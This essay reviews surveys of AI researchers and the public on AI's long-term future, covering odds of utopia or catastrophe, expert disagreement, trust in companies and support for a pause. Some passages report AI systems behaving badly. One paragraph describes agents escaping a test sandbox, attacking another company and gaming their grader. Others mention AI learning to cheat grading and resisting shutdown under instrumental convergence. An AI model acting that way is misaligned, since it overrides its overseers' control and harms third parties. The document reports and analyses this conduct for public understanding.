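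A 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closer to asking about the value of the future. He asked people at organisations working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30 per cent. Subtracting that from 100 doesn't give a probability of utopia either, because the question left out futures that people ruin with AI that works as intended.

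Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is one of the few researchers to have published separate figures for AI takeover and for other ways of ruining the future. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, whether through takeover, extinction from other causes, or mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. These estimates imply that even without a takeover, the chance of things going irreversibly wrong would be almost a third (24/78). Christiano warned that he would give different numbers on different days, but these suggest he thought that avoiding takeover would make a good future more likely than not, though far from certain.

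### What AI researchers in general expect

Most respondents to the most widely quoted survey on the future of AI do not work on safety. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in a journal in October 2025, when they were already out of date because the field changes so fast.

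The survey asked people to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes for humanity:

1. extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing
2. on balance good
3. more or less neutral
4. on balance bad
5. extremely bad, such as human extinction

"Extremely good" is the closest any large survey has come to asking about utopia. It is a looser standard than utopia in one way, since human flourishing could grow rapidly while many people stayed poor. Respondents also weren't asked to assume that alignment had succeeded, so their answers are evidence about whether they expect advanced AI to lead to utopia, not whether they think it would if it were aligned.

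The median researcher gave "extremely good" 10 per cent and "extremely bad" 5 per cent. Earlier surveys used the same categories, including one that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019:

| Survey | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 20% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 20% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 5% |

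Researchers' hopes for the best outcome seem to have halved between 2019 and 2022, before most of them had used a capable chatbot. Some of the change may be because different people replied.

Few researchers were certain about the outcome. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Researchers who expect AI to end disease may therefore disagree about the odds with those who expect it to end humanity, while both groups take the other's scenario seriously.

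AI Impacts surveyed another group in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 1,580 researchers took part, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent in the later survey. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

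Despite their worry, researchers disagreed about the pace of progress. When asked which pace over five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of researchers in the later round chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

More recent polls find moderate hope. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected it to be fairly or very good and 9.7 per cent extremely bad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5 per cent of a broad panel of experts predicted a positive effect on the United States over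 20 years, though a positive effect is a much lower standard than utopia.

### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind such different estimates. The "P(doom)" in the title is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, with no goals of its own, that people can switch off. The other sees future AI as an agent that may resist control. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

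| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

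The split matters for the utopian case because people who see AI as a tool expect alignment to succeed, so for them the conditional and overall claims are nearly the same. Safety researchers are also more impressed by current AI than other experts are (third row), which helps explain both their fears and their belief that enormous benefits are possible.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. People who knew the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

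But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field had respondents read a short passage about AI and answer again, their views barely changed. A few pages can't replace real study, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments.

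The figures for safety researchers are especially shaky. These researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers wanted people to build AI that outperforms humans "eventually, but not soon", rather than never. That is consistent with hope for its benefits, but the group is too small to support firm conclusions about the profession.

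### Positions within the profession

Citing individual researchers shows the range of views better than it shows how common each view is. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are among the most optimistic. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent.

| Researchers | If alignment succeeds | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A wonderful future, if AI pursues what humanity would ideally want | Disaster by default |
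| MacAskill | A future far short of the best, unless people aim well or strike good bargains | Survival likely, flourishing much less so |
| Christiano | In 2023, a good chance of keeping humanity's prospects | In 2026, a high risk of takeover soon |
| Pope and Belrose | Not their main subject | Takeover very unlikely |

Soares and MacAskill seem to contradict each other about what alignment would bring, mainly because they use the word differently. Soares takes alignment to include settling whose wishes count, while MacAskill thinks people could still get that wrong with aligned AI. They disagree more deeply about whether humanity will survive, which MacAskill thinks is probable and Soares thinks is very unlikely on the current path.

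Christiano has become more alarmed. In September 2026 he said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He didn't give a number for "high", so it's unclear exactly how much his view has changed since 2023. He worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that AI is learning to cheat the grading.

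Pope and Belrose argued that AI should be easier to control than people, because developers can inspect and adjust everything inside it, whereas parents and governments can only influence a person from outside. Some attendees at the 2026 Summit thought that alignment could prove solvable and that developers had greatly reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by trial and error. Others answered that current models were already misaligned in ways that would be deadly in more capable systems.

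The second group gained more evidence in July 2026, five months after the Summit survey, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment during a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test graded them and to outwit it. This is close to the behaviour that Christiano fears, and it counts against the view that developers already get the goals they train for. But the agents sought a better score rather than power over people, and researchers still disagree about whether more capable systems would stop there.

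## What the public believes

Most people will never work on AI, but they would have to live in whatever future it brings. Polls can measure four attitudes to that future, which are easy to confuse:

| Attitude | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Hope | What would you most like AI to do? |
| Expectation | What do you think AI will do? |
| Trust | Do you trust AI companies to make decisions about it? |
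| Consent | Should anyone be allowed to build it, and on what terms? |

A poll in which people say they want cures is evidence that they accept the goal claim, that a future with such cures is worth working for. It doesn't show whether they expect that future or accept the risks of pursuing it. A woman whose mother has Alzheimer's may hope that AI will cure the disease, doubt that it will, distrust the companies that promise a cure, and still want them to try, while her neighbour may expect the cure and want the companies to stop.

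Pollsters have mostly asked about parts of the utopian promise, such as medicine or economic growth, instead of describing a world with plenty for everyone and no serious disease. Karnofsky's survey of imagined utopias came closer, but he asked only how appealing they were. How pollsters recruit people also matters. Some pick home addresses at random, while others rely on people who volunteer for online surveys and are probably more comfortable with technology than most.

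### What people hope for

Anthropic (2026) paid for an unusually large survey of Americans' hopes for AI, the Anthropic Public Record. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 members of its online panel, aged 16 and over, to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's came first, chosen by 48 per cent, followed by helping people with disabilities, chosen by 36 per cent. Making life easier in general was chosen by 23 per cent. If people had chosen at random, each item would have got about 18 per cent, so cures were nearly three times as popular as chance would predict, while an easier life was only slightly more popular than chance would predict.

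People were choosing from a list written by a company whose chief executive promises to cure diseases. Answers can be quite different when people describe their hopes in their own words. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewed about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, and Claude sorted them by what each most wanted from AI. The largest group, 18.8 per cent, wanted to do their jobs better, usually by handing over routine tasks. One American healthcare worker said that less paperwork left more time to explain things to patients' families. Another 13.7 per cent of users wanted personal growth or emotional wellbeing.

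These users are not a random sample, and people asked about a tool they use at work will naturally talk about work. But many hoped AI would improve their jobs, whereas Musk predicts it will make jobs optional.

The two main utopian promises appealed to the public before ChatGPT was released. *Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reported a representative survey of British adults about four hopes and four fears that recur in stories about AI. Each hope had a matching fear. For example, AI might free people from work or make them obsolete, and it might extend their lives or cost them their humanity. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, made more people excited than concerned.

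In the Public Record, the most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself, at 56 per cent. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that AI "going rogue" came last, at 27 per cent. The figures for fears and hopes aren't comparable, because people could name only three hopes but could say they were worried about all 20 listed harms.

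The most common fear about AI is job loss, which is a problem for the utopian case because its economic argument relies on machines replacing workers to make goods cheap. The promise of cures doesn't have this problem, since hardly anyone would object to a cancer drug just because a machine designed it.

### What people expect

Americans expect AI to help medicine far more than they expect it to help the economy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what type of impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The centre used a randomly recruited panel, and asked 1,330 adults about some areas in February and March 2026 and 1,320 adults about the rest in June and July. These are some of the answers:

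| Area | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |

Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas where more people expected good than harm. Someone who thinks AI will find a few useful antibiotics could answer "very positive", so this result doesn't show that people expect AI to end disease. People also seem warier of AI in the clinic than in the laboratory. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans divided about its effect on health care.

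Public expectations of AI's effect on the economy depend on whether the question is about growth or jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online poll of more than 7,300 adults that the research company CivicScience ran for Axios from 1 to 26 October 2026. People who thought AI would lead to faster economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but people who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by 30.4 points.

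This looks inconsistent with Annenberg's finding that twice as many people expect AI to hurt the economy as to help it. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. But people who judge the economy by whether they can find work and pay their bills could easily expect it to grow faster and still get worse.

Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and their share is growing. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 randomly recruited adults in June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one per cent said fewer, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and 5 per cent said more. The question didn't mention whether people without jobs would have another income, so the answers don't distinguish people who dread a world with less work from those who would enjoy it.

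### How experts and the public differ

People who work on AI are much more hopeful. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024, and these are the shares who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

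| Effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| The United States overall | 56% | 17% |

The public was most optimistic about medical care, which also got the highest of these four scores from experts. The two groups disagreed most about work and money. Experts know more than the public about what AI can do, but most have no special knowledge of labour markets. About three-quarters of the experts also expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public, and people who expect to benefit from a technology may find it easier to believe that their country will too.

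The public has not become more hopeful since. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. Only 16 per cent expected it to be positive, while 40 per cent expected it to be negative. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23 per cent expecting a positive effect and 31 per cent a negative one.

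### Anthropic's staff and the public

A more recent study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compares the public's answers with those of staff at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic asked both groups mostly the same questions in August 2026. It polled 1,334 employees itself and used the polling company Morning Consult to survey 10,980 adults from an online panel of volunteers.

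The researchers asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Ninety-one per cent of staff and 39 per cent of adults expected AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030. NDTV reports that the adult figure was 44 per cent when Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 people in September.

The public's figures are slightly inflated. According to Park (2026) in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, the researchers left out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 per cent, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

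Americans and Anthropic staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current systems could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. The groups disagreed about what AI would be able to do in the future. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 per cent of Americans thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 per cent of staff.

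TecnoAndroid points out that Anthropic's value depends heavily on what people expect from future AI, which gives its staff a motive for optimism. But employees who only wanted to praise their product would probably have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. It seems more likely that they sincerely expect fast progress, either because they have watched it happen or because everyone around them expects it. Neither reason makes them experts on how long it takes to turn a discovery into a treatment.

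In the same report, the typical adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the typical employee's implied 17.1 per cent. If growth stayed at those rates, output would rise tenfold in about 44 years and 15 years respectively. Park explains that the researchers put each person's answers about matters such as how much time AI saves into an economic model that Anthropic had built. Nobody had to name a growth rate, so the figures combine people's beliefs with the company's assumptions about how an economy works. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about 10 per cent of respondents had views in line with the model's most extreme scenario.

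People who have to name a number themselves are more cautious. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve, and his colleagues collected growth forecasts from 401 members of the public, as well as economists, skilled forecasters and AI specialists. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, by klementoninvesting, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent a year, even if AI progressed rapidly. An ordinary person's guess about national growth is unreliable, but the comparison is a good reason not to report 5.4 per cent as what Americans expect.

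### Moods at home and abroad

The best-known polling question about AI measures general mood rather than any one of the four attitudes. Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent more excited and 37 per cent equally both. In 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 37 per cent were more concerned and 18 per cent more excited.

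Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Overall concern has barely changed since then, although AI has improved enormously. But among adults under 30, it rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. They use chatbots more than older people do, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their concern.

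The question is of limited use for judging whether people accept the utopian case, because it is about daily life. A man who is delighted by AI's prospects in cancer research but hates what chatbots have done to his children's homework might well say he is more concerned than excited.

Americans are also unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question. In that 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with about a third of people in the typical country and 16 per cent in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

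The Chinese figure is probably too high, because Ipsos surveyed people online and its Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than the general population. But the differences between countries are still too large to treat American opinion as representative of the world. They may partly reflect recent experience. People who saw wages rise quickly as new technology arrived have more reason to expect the same from AI than people whose town lost its factory.

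### Whom people trust

In Anthropic's Public Record, 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI should be built and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20 per cent, and independent experts got the highest share, 43 per cent. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent a result that reflects badly on its own industry, so its sponsorship is less of a concern here than for the question about cures.

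The question is about who should make decisions. People can believe a company's predictions and still distrust its decisions. For example, a person might think Amodei is right about medicine but not want him to choose how much danger everyone else has to live with.

People who are optimistic about AI don't seem to trust the companies developing it much more than others do. The experts in Pew's 2024 comparison were far more hopeful than the public, but 55 per cent of them had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59 per cent. The gap was wider between experts at universities, 60 per cent of whom lacked confidence, and those at private companies, 39 per cent of whom did.

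People who distrust the companies may not trust anyone else to restrain them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Yet 71 per cent in the Public Record wanted the government to be involved. These answers are compatible, because someone can expect the government to regulate AI badly and still think that leaving it to the companies would be worse.

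*Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports on polling in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions, though a majority agreed that it would alleviate suffering. People who held both views evidently don't think the benefits depend on machines having good judgement. That is a reasonable view of an AI that designs drugs for doctors to test, but it would be hard to maintain about a superintelligence running the economy.

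### What people would consent to

A majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63 per cent said it was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent said too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71 per cent said it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, so pollsters have also asked about particular policies.

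Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* gives the full wording of its survey question. Verasight told people that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause" on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and asked whether they supported the idea. Most did, but the question mentioned only experts who favored a pause and left out what people might lose by waiting, such as earlier cures.

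For *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and asked about an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most informative questions because it made people choose between policies. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online volunteer panels on 10 and 11 June 2026.

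| Pollster | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | A temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% for |
| AI Policy Institute | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
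| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |

The last two rows show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. The ban was the same in both, and would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe. It won easily against no regulation but lost by more than three to one against mandatory standards. Campaigners for a ban and AI companies could each quote one of these results as proof that Americans agree with them. Together, the results suggest that most voters would let companies go ahead under strict rules, but would prefer a halt to no regulation.

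The 82 per cent result is weaker evidence because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and few would say that companies should build something they can't control. The hard questions are how a company would demonstrate control and who would judge whether it had succeeded. Someone who trusts independent experts and someone who trusts nobody could both agree with the statement but might never accept the same test.

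Support for a permanent ban is harder to measure. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters supported the proposal in a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress. Because the proposal combined the two measures, the poll doesn't show how many voters wanted the permanent ban and how many mainly wanted the pause.

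Many of the people who want a pause must also hope for cures. If 48 per cent of Americans put curing disease among their top hopes and 67 per cent favour a pause, at least 15 per cent do both, and the real overlap is probably much larger. These views are consistent, just as a patient can want an operation and still insist that the surgeon finish training first. We can't tell from these results how long people would wait for cures, or what chance of catastrophe they would accept to get them sooner, which are the quantities Jones and Bostrom try to calculate.

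Many people expect companies to build advanced AI whether or not the public consents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and that a majority expected someone to build superhuman AI. Years earlier, the British adults whom Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed thought they had no influence over how AI developed. Some said that corporations and governments had all the power, while others thought that nobody could stop technology.
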